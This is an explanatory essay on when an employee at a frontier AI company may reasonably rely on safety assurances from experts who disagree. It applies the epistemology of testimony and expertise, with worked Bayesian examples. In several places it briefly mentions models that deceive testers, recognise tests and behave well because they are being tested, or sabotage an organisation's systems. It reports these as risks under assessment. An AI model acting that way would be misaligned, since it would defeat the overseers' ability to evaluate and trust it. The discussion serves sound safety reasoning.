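# Reasonable reliance on employer and expert safety assurances when experts disagree

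## What relying on a safety assurance involves

People who work on a dangerous technology can rarely check for themselves that it is safe, so they carry on because someone better placed to judge tells them it is. A safety assurance is a statement, intended for others to rely on, that the risk of some activity is low or acceptable. Epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief), ethics and the law all address when it is reasonable to rely on one. The question has become pressing in AI, where experts disagree sharply about the danger of a catastrophe and many of those who offer assurances profit from the work.

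An infrastructure engineer at a frontier AI company, one of the few firms that build the most capable models, might, for example, maintain the training clusters, the linked processors on which the company trains its models. She has never designed a safety test. The company's safety team has told her that the next model's catastrophic risk is low, meaning that the model is unlikely to cause harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. She is a novice on this subject because she doesn't know enough about the field to settle the question herself. If she repairs a failed rack of processors because the team has told her the risk is low, she relies on the assurance; that is, she acts as if it were true, whether or not she fully believes it. If she also comes to believe it because the safety team does, without checking the team's reasons, she defers.

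### Who gives the assurance

The engineer's assurance came from the safety team, but it could have come from the company's leaders or from credentialed outside experts. These groups differ in what they know and what they stand to gain.

The safety team has the most direct access to the evidence because it runs the tests and sees the raw results, many of which are never made public. Ordinary employees may also see some of this unpublished material. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, withheld some passages from the public version of a pilot risk report but shared them with an internal Stress-Testing Team, its technical employees more broadly, and METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. An engineer with this access could read what the reviewers read, but she lacks the training to judge the argument, and probably the time. The safety team's members benefit financially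 from a successful launch because they draw salaries from the company and often hold shares in it. Missing a danger, however, would damage their professional reputations.

Leaders usually get only a summary of the test results, but they know other things that matter: the release date, what competitors are about to do, how much money depends on the launch, and what they would do if a test went badly. They also tend to gain the most from going ahead. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These anonymous fears don't prove what any executive has decided. OpenAI responded by pointing to new safety requirements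 that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Still, the engineer can hardly treat "the company" as a single source when her colleagues and her chief executive may disagree.

Outside experts rely on what the company shows them and on their own knowledge. METR (2026) received non-public material when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development as very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. This is a judgment of the report's argument and does not imply that the risk was high. Evaluators of this kind do not sell models, but they depend on companies for continued access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the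 danger from AI agents working inside the companies that build them. Many other credentialed people have seen no internal material from any company and speak from general knowledge of the field. They may be more independent but much less informed.

### What "the risk is low" can mean

People who give assurances use much the same words for at least three different claims:

- they looked for a danger and did not find it;
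- the probability of serious harm is low;
- the risk is acceptable, all things considered.

Anthropic's February 2026 report contains something close to each. One threat it covers is sabotage, where a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and did not believe that it had dangerous coherent goals or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. The second belief matters because a model able to fool its testers would pass whether or not it was dangerous, and finding nothing counts against a danger only to the extent that the tests would have detected it. Tests also become less informative once models reach the top of the scale, because a slightly stronger model and a far stronger one then get the same score. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising,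 no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted Anthropic's admission in August that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in capability.

Inferring "the probability is low" from "we found nothing" therefore takes an extra step, and the estimate is usually given in words rather than numbers. In February Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In April it called the overall risk from its new Claude Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for previous models. By August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company had raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) from very low to low. An engineer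 who hears "low" cannot tell whether the speaker means one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

Someone relying on a safety rating also needs to know what it covers. Anthropic distinguishes marginal risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers, from absolute risk, which the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A company with many competitors could truthfully describe its marginal risk as low while the industry as a whole posed a serious risk. A rating for one model does not apply to a series of models. If each of ten successive models had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

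Whether a risk is acceptable is a further question, which no test can answer. Anthropic judged that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do a number of potentially beneficial things. Agreeing with this means accepting the risk ratings, the value of those benefits, the likelihood that the company will deliver them, and the fairness of asking the people exposed to bear the risk. A patient may sensibly accept a 5% chance of dying in an operation that will otherwise save her life, but a much smaller risk can be intolerable if someone else imposes it for a trivial benefit. Skill at testing models gives nobody special authority over such judgements, so the engineer could completely trust the safety team's estimate of the probability without having settled whether the risk is acceptable.

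### Belief, action and blame

Even after she has worked out who gave the assurance and what they meant by it, she can still ask whether she is justified in believing it, whether she may act on it, and whether she would be to blame if it turned out false. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers.

It can be reasonable to believe an assurance but not to act on it. A case that Parfit (1988) used for a related purpose in *What We Together Do* can illustrate this. Ten miners are trapped by rising water, all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Closing Gate 1 saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing Gate 2 does the reverse. Closing Gate 3 saves nine wherever they are. At even odds, Gates 1 and 2 each save five people on average, so the rescuer ought to close Gate 3, even though one of the other gates would certainly have saved all ten. If a foreman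 then says that the men are in shaft A, and his word makes this 85% likely, the rescuer might quite reasonably believe him. But closing Gate 1 would save 8.5 people on average, while closing Gate 3 would still save nine. If the rescuer's aim is to save the most people on average, he should not act on the foreman's word unless the probability that the men are in A is above 90%.

So the engineer may be justified in believing the safety team without being entitled to act as though the question were settled. She might also doubt the assurance and still be right to repair the rack, for instance if the safety team's own tests are running on it.

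Blame is easier to consider in a simpler case. Alvarez and Littlejohn's *When Ignorance is No Excuse* mentions someone who puts sugar in the tea without knowing that the sugar contains arsenic. If he is the host, using his own sugar bowl, and his guest dies, then given the facts he ought not to have added the sugar. But he did nothing wrong given his evidence, because sugar bowls normally contain sugar, and no sensible person would blame him.

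The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* reports the terms Parfit later used for these verdicts. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, were the person to know all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong were the person to believe what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and were those beliefs true. An act is permissible in either sense when it is not wrong in that sense. A sincere belief does not make an act permissible in the evidence-relative sense. If the bowl had carried a poison label that the host failed to take in, his act would have been wrong in that sense however confident he was that the bowl held sugar.

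Within a company, it can be unclear whose evidence counts as "the available evidence". The safety team may have a worrying result that the engineer has never seen. Repairing the rack could then be permissible given her evidence but wrong given theirs. If she is free to ask for the result and doesn't, it is less clear that the result falls outside her evidence.

Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, objects to multiplying verdicts in this way. He imagines a doctor who asks which drug to give a patient. Drug A would in fact be best, she believes B is best, and the evidence favours C. An adviser who replies that she ought objectively to give A, subjectively B and prospectively C has not helped her, because she can act on only one answer. Zimmerman is surely right about the person who is deciding. For the engineer, the answer has to depend on evidence because, as Parfit observed in 1988, people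 can aim at the truth only by aiming at what they have reason to believe. The fact-relative verdict is still useful afterwards for recording that something went wrong, even where nobody was at fault.

People often confuse the remaining term, "excused", with "justified". The classic account of the difference is J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). To justify an act is to admit doing it and argue that it was right, or at least permissible. To excuse it is to admit that it was bad but deny full responsibility. Austin's examples are killing in battle, which calls for a justification, and killing by accident, which calls for an excuse. The exact line is contested, and Baron remarks in *Excuses, Excuses* on how hard it has been to agree on what the difference is. The host's case shows why, since he did something wrong and has an excuse if we judge him by the facts, but did nothing wrong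 and needs no excuse if we judge him by his evidence. Alvarez and Littlejohn report little disagreement that blameless ignorance of fact clears a person of blame, but philosophers still debate whether it also removes the obligation.

If the next model did cause a disaster, the engineer could likewise defend herself in two ways. She could say that keeping the clusters running was the right decision given everything she had reason to believe, or she could concede that it was wrong but say that she had no fair chance of knowing. The second defense offers an excuse, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines as something that blocks blame for a wrong act. An excuse does not make the act permissible. Her ignorance may not even fully excuse her, since most philosophers think that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who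 is to blame for it. Nor does the prospect of an excuse help her decide tonight, because it gives her no reason to think that the repair is all right.

### Why she depends on others, and who carries the risk

An employee can check only a little of a safety assurance for herself. Anthropic's February report runs to about a hundred pages and covers deception by models, hidden reasoning, interpretability (the study of how models work internally), chemical and biological weapons, monitoring software and the protection of model files from theft. Probably no one person could master all of it. The biologist who assesses weapons risk has to take an interpretability researcher's word about the model's internals, and both have to take the engineer's word that the cluster ran the job they asked for. If they all waited until they had verified everything, no work would get done, including safety work.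 Relying on colleagues is normal and mostly sensible, which is why an employee can do it for years without noticing that a particular assurance needed more scrutiny.

An engineer has a special reason to examine Anthropic's safety assurances closely, because many other people could be harmed if those assurances are wrong. A climber who trusts a bad assurance about her own rope is the one who gets hurt. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. These harms would fall on billions of people who never joined the company or agreed to the risk. The engineer is exposed too, but she is one person among billions, and she is paid a salary.

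Philosophers dispute how much this matters morally. Jeff McMahan discusses a careful driver who keeps her car in good order, loses control through no fault of her own and is about to kill someone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains, McMahan holds that her driving was permissible given her evidence but impermissible given the facts, and that she is not culpable. But because she knowingly took up a risky activity, he thinks it fairer for her to bear the harm than for the victim to bear it. Seth Lazar objects that ordinary risk-taking followed by freakish bad luck is too slight a basis for so heavy a burden. Jonathan Quong argues that careful driving does enough good overall that nobody has a right to have others refrain from it.

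Quong's defence would apply to the engineer if building frontier models were like careful driving, a practice whose overall benefits justify its risks. But claiming that the benefits justify the risks amounts to claiming that the risk is acceptable, which is the part of the assurance her safety team is least qualified to give. McMahan's principle would also do little for people outside the company, because a driver can sometimes bear the harm in her victim's place, but no engineer or company could do that after a global catastrophe.

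## When it is justified to defer to a single expert

Suppose every expert the engineer has heard from agrees with the safety team that the next model's risk is low. She hasn't examined the team's reasons, and she couldn't judge them if she did. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a belief like hers that the risk is low can still be rational. On his account, a layperson has good reasons to believe something if she has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it.

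The engineer accepts the team's assurance because the team ran the tests, its members have the right training, and they spent months on the work. Hardwig denies that these facts about the team are evidence that the model is safe. Learning that the team has evidence does not strengthen the case for the model's safety, and a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. If two hundred engineers accept the assurance on the team's word and the team's tests were faulty, neither the team nor the engineers have good evidence.

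Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", mainly because refusing to defer would be worse. Someone who insisted on working everything out for herself would end up with crude and untested opinions. A modern society holds far more relevant knowledge than one person could learn, so if only first-hand evidence made beliefs rational, people would become less rational as their society learned more. Scientists also have to rely on others. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

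### Evidence about the speaker

In a 1991 paper Hardwig called this kind of trust "at least partially blind" and then, as Goldman (2001) notes in *Experts*, called it simply blind. The qualification is worth keeping, because the engineer can learn a good deal about the team even though she can't judge whether its reasons are good.

Under Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle (1993), a person is entitled to accept anything that she understands and that someone presents to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. She doesn't first need evidence that this speaker, or speakers in general, are reliable. Such principles appeal partly because nobody seems able to gather enough first-hand evidence to show that testimony is generally reliable. Goldman is not convinced that the evidence is so limited. A small child who hears people talk about a cat can see that they are looking at it, so she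 may learn early that speakers usually know what they are talking about.

Goldman leaves that dispute open because evidence about the speaker matters on either view. If a passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, whether you should believe it depends partly on whether he is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old. In another example, you are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. The blindfold is a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Burge can accept Goldman's verdicts in both cases, since stronger reasons can override his principle. Someone who has worked at a company for years will rarely need a default rule, because she already knows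 a lot about who is speaking and what they could see.

### Who counts as an expert

Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone with an extensive fund of knowledge, by which he means true beliefs, and the skills to apply it successfully to new questions. An expert must know much more than most people and also meet some absolute standard, so avoiding a few popular errors is not enough. A reputational expert is someone many people believe to be an expert, whether or not he is one. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann gives the example of Franz Gall, who judged personality from the shape of the skull. Gall was never an expert, because nobody can competently judge personality that way.

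The engineer wants to know whether the assurance is true, and an expert's reputation helps with that only as evidence of competence. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, whom Watson (2025) criticises in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, give reputation a larger role. They hold that a person has expert authority only if the public regards him as an expert.

Goldman also separates the primary questions in a field from the secondary ones. Here the primary question is whether the model will cause a catastrophe, and the secondary questions include what the tests found and what leading researchers make of the results. Goldman allows that someone who has mastered the secondary questions may be an expert in a weak sense even if he is largely wrong about the primary ones. A competent safety team has this weak expertise. Strong expertise is much harder to establish, because nobody has been able to compare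 a long run of forecasts about AI catastrophe with what happened.

Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, objects to defining expertise by true beliefs at all. He imagines Max, who can't do advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who immediately answers any question he asks. Max has many true mathematical beliefs and can easily acquire more, but he isn't a mathematician. Grundmann therefore defines experts by the evidence they have and their skill in reasoning from it. An executive who repeats the safety team's rating is in Max's position. He may well be right, but the engineer shouldn't count his word as a second expert opinion.

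### Should an expert's word replace her own reasons?

The engineer may have relevant reasons of her own, such as a critical article she has read or a test transcript that worried her. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) defends the preemption thesis, which holds that an authority's belief replaces a layperson's other reasons on the question rather than being added to them. By an authority, Zagzebski means someone whom the layperson judges, after thinking as carefully as she can, to be a better guide to the truth than her own efforts. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light, and although she knows she is late, she gives that no weight in deciding whether to stop.

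Raz's argument for preemption compares track records:

1. On some range of questions, the authority makes fewer mistakes than the layperson.
2. If the layperson gives the authority's view extra weight but also consults her own, she will sometimes still contradict the authority.
3. When she agrees with the authority, she makes mistakes at the authority's rate. When she contradicts it, she makes them at her own, higher rate.
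4. She can therefore match the authority's record only by letting its view replace hers every time.

Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on only 75% of trials. If their guesses are otherwise unrelated to the flashes, they are right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

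In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends the thesis on different grounds, which he first worked out with Constantin. He argues that a layperson who combines an expert's judgement with evidence the expert has already considered will reach a conclusion at least slightly different from the expert's. Her conclusion will most likely be irrational, since the expert has weighed the same evidence with more skill.

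One risk is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a worrying test result is ten times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. This factor of ten is called the result's likelihood ratio. The safety team has already taken the result into account and puts the probability of danger at 2%, which is odds of 2 to 98. If the engineer now multiplies those odds by ten, she gets 20 to 98, or about 17%, but only because she has counted the result a second time.

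Grundmann compares hearing an expert's judgement to learning that a red light is shining on some objects that look red. The objects may still be red, but their appearance is no longer a reason to think so, and looking harder won't help. Likewise, a layperson who learns an expert's judgement can no longer rely on her own reading of the evidence. Philosophers call this kind of information an undercutting defeater, in contrast to a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that a belief is false.

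This argument is more modest than Zagzebski's because it applies only under three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence permits more than one equally rational conclusion. The last condition may well fail for catastrophic AI risk, where two careful people could reasonably reach different estimates from the same few test results. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* (2021) argues that some qualified versions of preemptionism can't explain how a layperson could ever rationally go on disagreeing with an authority, and that the rest neglect, among other things, how far a belief's justification depends on a person's other beliefs. Grundmann has since defended preemption in his book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*,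 which, according to the Social Science Research Council, aims to respect experts' authority without exempting it from laypeople's scrutiny.

### The expert as adviser

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects preemption, the view that an expert's word should replace one's own reasons. She treats an expert as an adviser whose word is evidence to be weighed with everything else. Her model is the expert witness. Jurors hear experts from both sides and must reach a verdict on all the evidence, and there would be little point in having a jury if an expert's word replaced the jurors' own reasons.

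Lackey has two good replies to Raz. A layperson could match the authority's record without discarding her own reasons if she always treated the authority's word as strong enough to outweigh them. She could beat that record by following the authority except when she knew it was wrong. Lackey adds that preemption leaves people badly placed if they later lose faith in their authority, because they have had no reason to gather or think about other evidence. An engineer who stopped reading about AI risk when she joined the company would have little else to rely on if she discovered that the safety team had misled her.

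An adviser also has to be able to explain their advice. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague told her so. Matilda hasn't seen the scans and can't answer his questions. She may know the diagnosis is correct, but Lackey argues she isn't in a position to assert it flatly as an expert. The same applies to a manager who announces that the risk is low but can't say what was tested.

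However, good explanations are weaker evidence of expertise than Lackey suggests. Grundmann points out that a quack may argue as fluently as a real expert, and that people have successfully taught astrology and alchemy. Weighing also has risks. Lackey gives the example of a person who is bad at recognising sexist remarks but has a colleague who is excellent at it. That person will do worse by mixing her own unreliable impressions with the colleague's verdict than by taking the colleague's word. Similarly, an employee who likes her job could talk herself out of a warning from the safety team by weighing it against reasons that would never otherwise have persuaded her. The adviser model can handle such cases by giving bad reasons almost no weight, but only if the person weighing them recognises that they are bad. In an earlier article, *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey concluded that neither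 always adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor always replacing one's own with them is the right general policy.

### An outrageous claim

The usual test case is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. The patient should clearly refuse, but it isn't obvious how preemption allows this, since the doctor's word has replaced the patient's own reasons, including his beliefs about safe doses. Zagzebski answers that the patient trusts those beliefs more than his judgement that the doctor is an authority, so he can stop treating the doctor as one. Lackey replies that the patient is then still weighing the doctor's word against his own beliefs. Zagzebski's answer also doesn't protect people who keep trusting an authority. If a churchgoer regards her pastor as a moral authority and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, preemption makes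 it rational for her to believe him for as long as she regards him that way.

Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, because a reason with no weight can't overturn anything. He argues instead that an expert's word replaces only the layperson's reasons within the expert's own field. The patient can still use logic, knowledge from other fields, and what he knows about other experts. He has never heard of a doctor prescribing so many pills, which suggests that this doctor's advice differs from the rest of the profession's. Grundmann accepts that in an isolated community with no access to other medical opinion, it could be rational to believe the doctor, which is hard to accept. Lackey's later *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises a related objection to both the original and the revised versions. If a predatory expert's word replaces his victims' own reasons, it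 may replace the reasons that would have protected them.

Grundmann is right, though, that a claim's seeming absurd proves little. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens another door with no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the contestant's chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet about 85% of people keep their first door because switching seems pointless. Claims in AI safety can seem absurd in the same way. A safety researcher might tell the engineer that he worries more about a model that behaved perfectly in a test than about one that misbehaved, because the model that behaved perfectly may have recognised that it was being tested. She shouldn't dismiss this just because it sounds backwards. But if he told her that no misuse of the model could ever hurt anyone, she could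 reject that on general knowledge alone.

### A failed test that the summary omits

Now suppose that while repairing the cluster, the engineer finds the log of a sabotage test that the model failed. In its summary, the safety team says it found no evidence of sabotage and doesn't mention the test.

Zagzebski's original thesis gives the wrong result here. If the team's word has replaced all her reasons on the question, the failed test no longer counts, and she can use it only by first deciding that the team is not an authority. On Lackey's view, the log is more evidence, and quite possibly strong evidence. Grundmann's version also allows her to use it, provided she has reason to think the team hasn't taken it into account. She can then multiply the odds by ten without double counting. If the team's 2% was reasonable without the failed test, and the test doesn't just repeat something the team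 already knew, her estimate should rise to about 17%.

But the team may have considered a result that its summary leaves out. It may have found a bug in the test, fixed it and run the test again, in which case her estimate should stay near 2%. It may never have seen the log, in which case she has evidence that the team needs. Or it may have left the result out because it was unwelcome, which would give her a reason to doubt its other statements as well. She can't tell which from the log alone, so she should ask. A specific answer that she can partly check, such as the date of the second run, is more useful than a general assurance that everything is under control.

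Lackey's model, combined with Grundmann's warning about double counting, is the better guide for an employee. The engineer should give the team's judgement far more weight than her own reading of evidence they have both seen, but she should give full weight to evidence the team has missed. She is also an expert on some things herself. If her records show that training was still going on the day a test was run on the finished model, according to the report, nobody's expertise in AI safety is a reason for her to ignore those records.

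### Defeaters an employee should look for

Four kinds of defeater matter most. The first three are undercutting, so they weaken an assurance without showing that the model is dangerous.

The expert may lack access to the evidence, like Goldman's blindfolded speaker. A very able outside scientist who has read only the published report can't vouch for results the company left out. Even the safety team may have tested an early version of the model, or had too little time with the final one. An employee without training in AI safety can often find this out by asking which version the team tested, how long they had, and what they weren't allowed to see.

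An expert may also be speaking outside their competence. Grundmann defines a field by its methods as well as its subject. An astronomer can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson can, but is no better at seeing with the naked eye that it has returned. An assurance of overall safety usually depends on both what a model can do and whether the company's managers will respect the limits placed on its use. A researcher who can measure whether the model helps with a dangerous laboratory procedure has no special skill in predicting what the managers will do.

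An expert's assurance is weaker evidence when she is not free to withhold it. Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to social pressure. He thinks such charges matter more when they come from laypeople than from other experts, because experts can test a biased colleague's arguments, whereas a layperson can only accept or reject them. For example, a head of safety might approve a "low" risk rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and, if she is free to refuse, only 10% of the time when it is high. For an engineer who started at even odds, her approval would make it about 90% likely that the risk is low. If pressure from above meant that she would approve the rating 90% of the time even when the risk was high, her approval would raise the probability only to about 51%, even if she were entirely sincere this time. Employees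 can look for signs that a safety team is free to refuse, such as whether it has ever delayed a launch and whether its members can dissent in writing without damaging their careers. A financial interest can weaken an assurance in a similar way even when nobody applies pressure.

Finally, an equally good expert may contradict the assurance. Burge's principle doesn't help in this case, because the engineer can't accept two statements she can see are incompatible. Preemption doesn't help either, since each authority's word would replace her reasons for believing the other. Hardwig says a layperson who can't rank the experts must suspend belief or, if that is impossible or undesirable, decide on grounds that are admittedly not rational. Goldman is more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence that might justify a novice in trusting one expert over another.

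## Choosing between experts who disagree

Suppose an outside researcher tells the engineer that the next model's catastrophic risk is not low, while her safety team still says it is low. She faces what Goldman calls the novice/two-expert problem, which is whether a novice can justifiably find one expert more credible than the other without becoming an expert herself.

Specialists can judge one another more easily. A chemist can compare a rival's claims with what she already knows about chemistry, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. The engineer is more like a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman identifies five possible sources of similar evidence about intellectual experts: their arguments, the agreement of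 further experts, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

### The arguments and the replies

An expert's argument usually contains many statements that a novice can't check, which Goldman calls esoteric, and a few that she can, which he calls exoteric. For the engineer, a claim about signs of deception in the model's internal activity is esoteric, while a claim about how many days the team had with the final version is exoteric. Even if she could check every premise, she often couldn't tell how strongly they support the conclusion. She can therefore rarely follow an argument well enough to accept its conclusion on that basis.

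She may still learn something from how the debate goes. Suppose the outside researcher offers a rebuttal each time the safety team presents evidence, and the team never rebuts anything he presents. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. He thinks it is a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign that the researcher knows more about the question, because greater knowledge would explain why the researcher always has an answer. Goldman puts much less weight on quick and fluent replies.

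An employee can often see more of how experts respond to objections than the public can. She may be able to read the comments on a draft risk report, attend the meeting where the team that wrote it defends it, and note which objections get a specific reply. If a researcher objects that the model may have recognised the tests as tests, and the team replies that the model passed them all, she can see that the team hasn't answered the objection.

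Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that such observations help much. In a long-running dispute, both sides will have replies that convince a layperson, and a well-prepared advocate will seem more convincing than a genuine expert who debates badly. This objection is stronger against televised debates than against written exchanges that go on for weeks, where polish matters less. But even in writing, an unanswered point can mislead the engineer, since the outside researcher may have no reply only because the company hasn't shown him the results he would need.

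### How many experts agree

The engineer might next ask how many other experts take each side. Goldman warns that the numbers may mean very little, as when a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman supports this warning with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

Let H be the claim that the model's risk is low, let X be an expert who says H, and let Y be a colleague who agrees with X. The engineer starts with some odds on H and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of what she hears. For X's word alone, the ratio is

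P(X says H | H) ÷ P(X says H | not-H),

where the vertical bar means "given that". If she hears from both X and Y, she multiplies that ratio by a second one:

P(Y agrees | X says H, and H) ÷ P(Y agrees | X says H, and not-H).

Y's agreement supports H only if this second ratio is greater than 1. If Y always agrees with X, the ratio is 1 ÷ 1. It is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time when H is true and 80% of the time when H is false, since 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X. At the other extreme, two experts' opinions are conditionally independent if, once we know whether H is true, one opinion does not help predict the other.

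Suppose the engineer starts at even odds that the risk is low, and that X would call it low 60% of the time if it were low and 20% of the time if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 3.

| What the engineer hears | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| X's report | 3 | 75% |
| X's report, and ten colleagues who repeat it | 3 × 1¹⁰ = 3 | 75% |
| X's report, and the approval of a reader who accepts every correct report and half of the mistaken ones | 3 × 2 = 6 | about 86% |
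| X's report, and the agreement of one independent reviewer as good as X | 3 × 3 = 9 | 90% |

If she mistook the ten colleagues for independent experts as good as X, she would triple her odds eleven times and end up more than 99.999% sure.

Experts who have never met can also fail to be independent. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut. They never misapply the method, and it is right 90% of the time. If they all judge a chicken to be male, an onlooker should be 90% confident that it is, just as if only one had judged it. Barnett's test for complete dependence is whether someone who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second with certainty. Two safety teams that run the same tests and interpret the results by the same rule come close to complete dependence, even if they work for rival companies.

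An employee can often find out how her colleagues reached their opinions. She can ask who ran their own tests, who only read the report, and whether the reviewers wrote down their views before they saw the team's. The order matters because members of an expert committee can be pressured to agree, since a unanimous report has more influence (Wright, 2024, *The Value of Independence between Experts*). Wright also argues that experts should differ in skills and background knowledge, because ten identical experts who each decide alone are like one person checking the same evidence ten times.

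### Coady's objection and Pollock's default

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, says that agreement between dependent sources is sometimes worth something, and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. The probabilities in Goldman's formula measure how strongly the novice's evidence supports believing something, so they can change when she learns who relies on whom. For example, people who repeat a weather forecast may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record rely on him, their reliance is evidence that he is reliable, and so indirectly evidence for his forecast.

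Coady calls the ability to recognise experts meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and describes how it applies to climate science. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of global warming from a few colleagues, their acceptance of that view would still be evidence for it, because they are good judges of which colleagues to believe.

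An example with assumed numbers shows how much of this Goldman can accept. Suppose the engineer thinks her safety team is equally likely to be competent or useless. A competent team would rate the risk low 90% of the time if it were low and 10% of the time if it were high. A useless team would rate it low half the time in either case. On average, then, a "low" rating has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, which raises her probability that the risk is low from 50% to 70%. She then learns that an experienced colleague, who relies on 90% of competent teams and 30% of useless ones, relies on this team. The combined likelihood ratio for the rating and his reliance is 0.48 ÷ 0.12, or 4, which raises her probability to 80%, although he has never looked at the tests.

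Goldman's formula gives the same answer. Given what the engineer knows, her colleague is more likely to agree with the team if the risk is low (about 69%) than if it is high (40%), so he is not a non-discriminating reflector. Coady is right that people who only defer can add evidence, but Goldman's mathematics still holds. Barnett attributes the extra evidence to the colleague's good opinion of the team. If the engineer had already known that her colleague had vetted and trusted the team, she would have reached 80% on hearing its rating, and his repeating it would have added nothing.

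So the engineer needs to know whether her colleagues have vetted the experts they rely on. They may rely on the safety team simply because safety is its job, in which case they would rely on a poor team just as readily. Coady offers only a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. He draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people who choose one after another follow those before them and disregard their own information.

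A novice often won't know how a group of experts reached their opinions. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat a factor they know nothing about as irrelevant until they learn otherwise. She could then assume that the experts are conditionally independent, and go by the number on each side, unless she had evidence against it. Goldman replies that she usually has such evidence already. Two people who work in the same field have very often taken their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third person or group, and a novice can know this without knowing the field. His reply applies well to AI safety, a young field in which many researchers have worked at the same few companies.

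It would also be a mistake to count all the experts who agree as one opinion. Goldman allows a novice to presume some independence among scientists who regularly criticise one another, and near-unanimity among them would carry weight. When opinion is more evenly divided, she can infer almost nothing from a small difference in numbers.

### Credentials and Anderson's criteria

Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement. A university that awards a doctorate certifies that the student has mastered the methods and basic facts its own experts accept. If those experts are wrong about the fundamentals, the doctorate is much weaker evidence.

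Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, relies on credentials more heavily. She asks whether technical policies can be democratically legitimate when citizens can't assess the science behind them. Her answer is yes, provided that citizens can reliably judge which experts are trustworthy and what those experts agree on. Levy reports two of her criteria:

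- **Position in a hierarchy of expertise.** A person with a master's degree outranks one with a bachelor's degree. Above them come people with doctorates, then active researchers, then researchers who have won major grants and awards.
- **Epistemic responsibility**, which includes responding to rivals' arguments.

A layperson should then look for a consensus among the experts who do well on Anderson's criteria. Anderson tried them on human-caused global warming and found that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily apply them.

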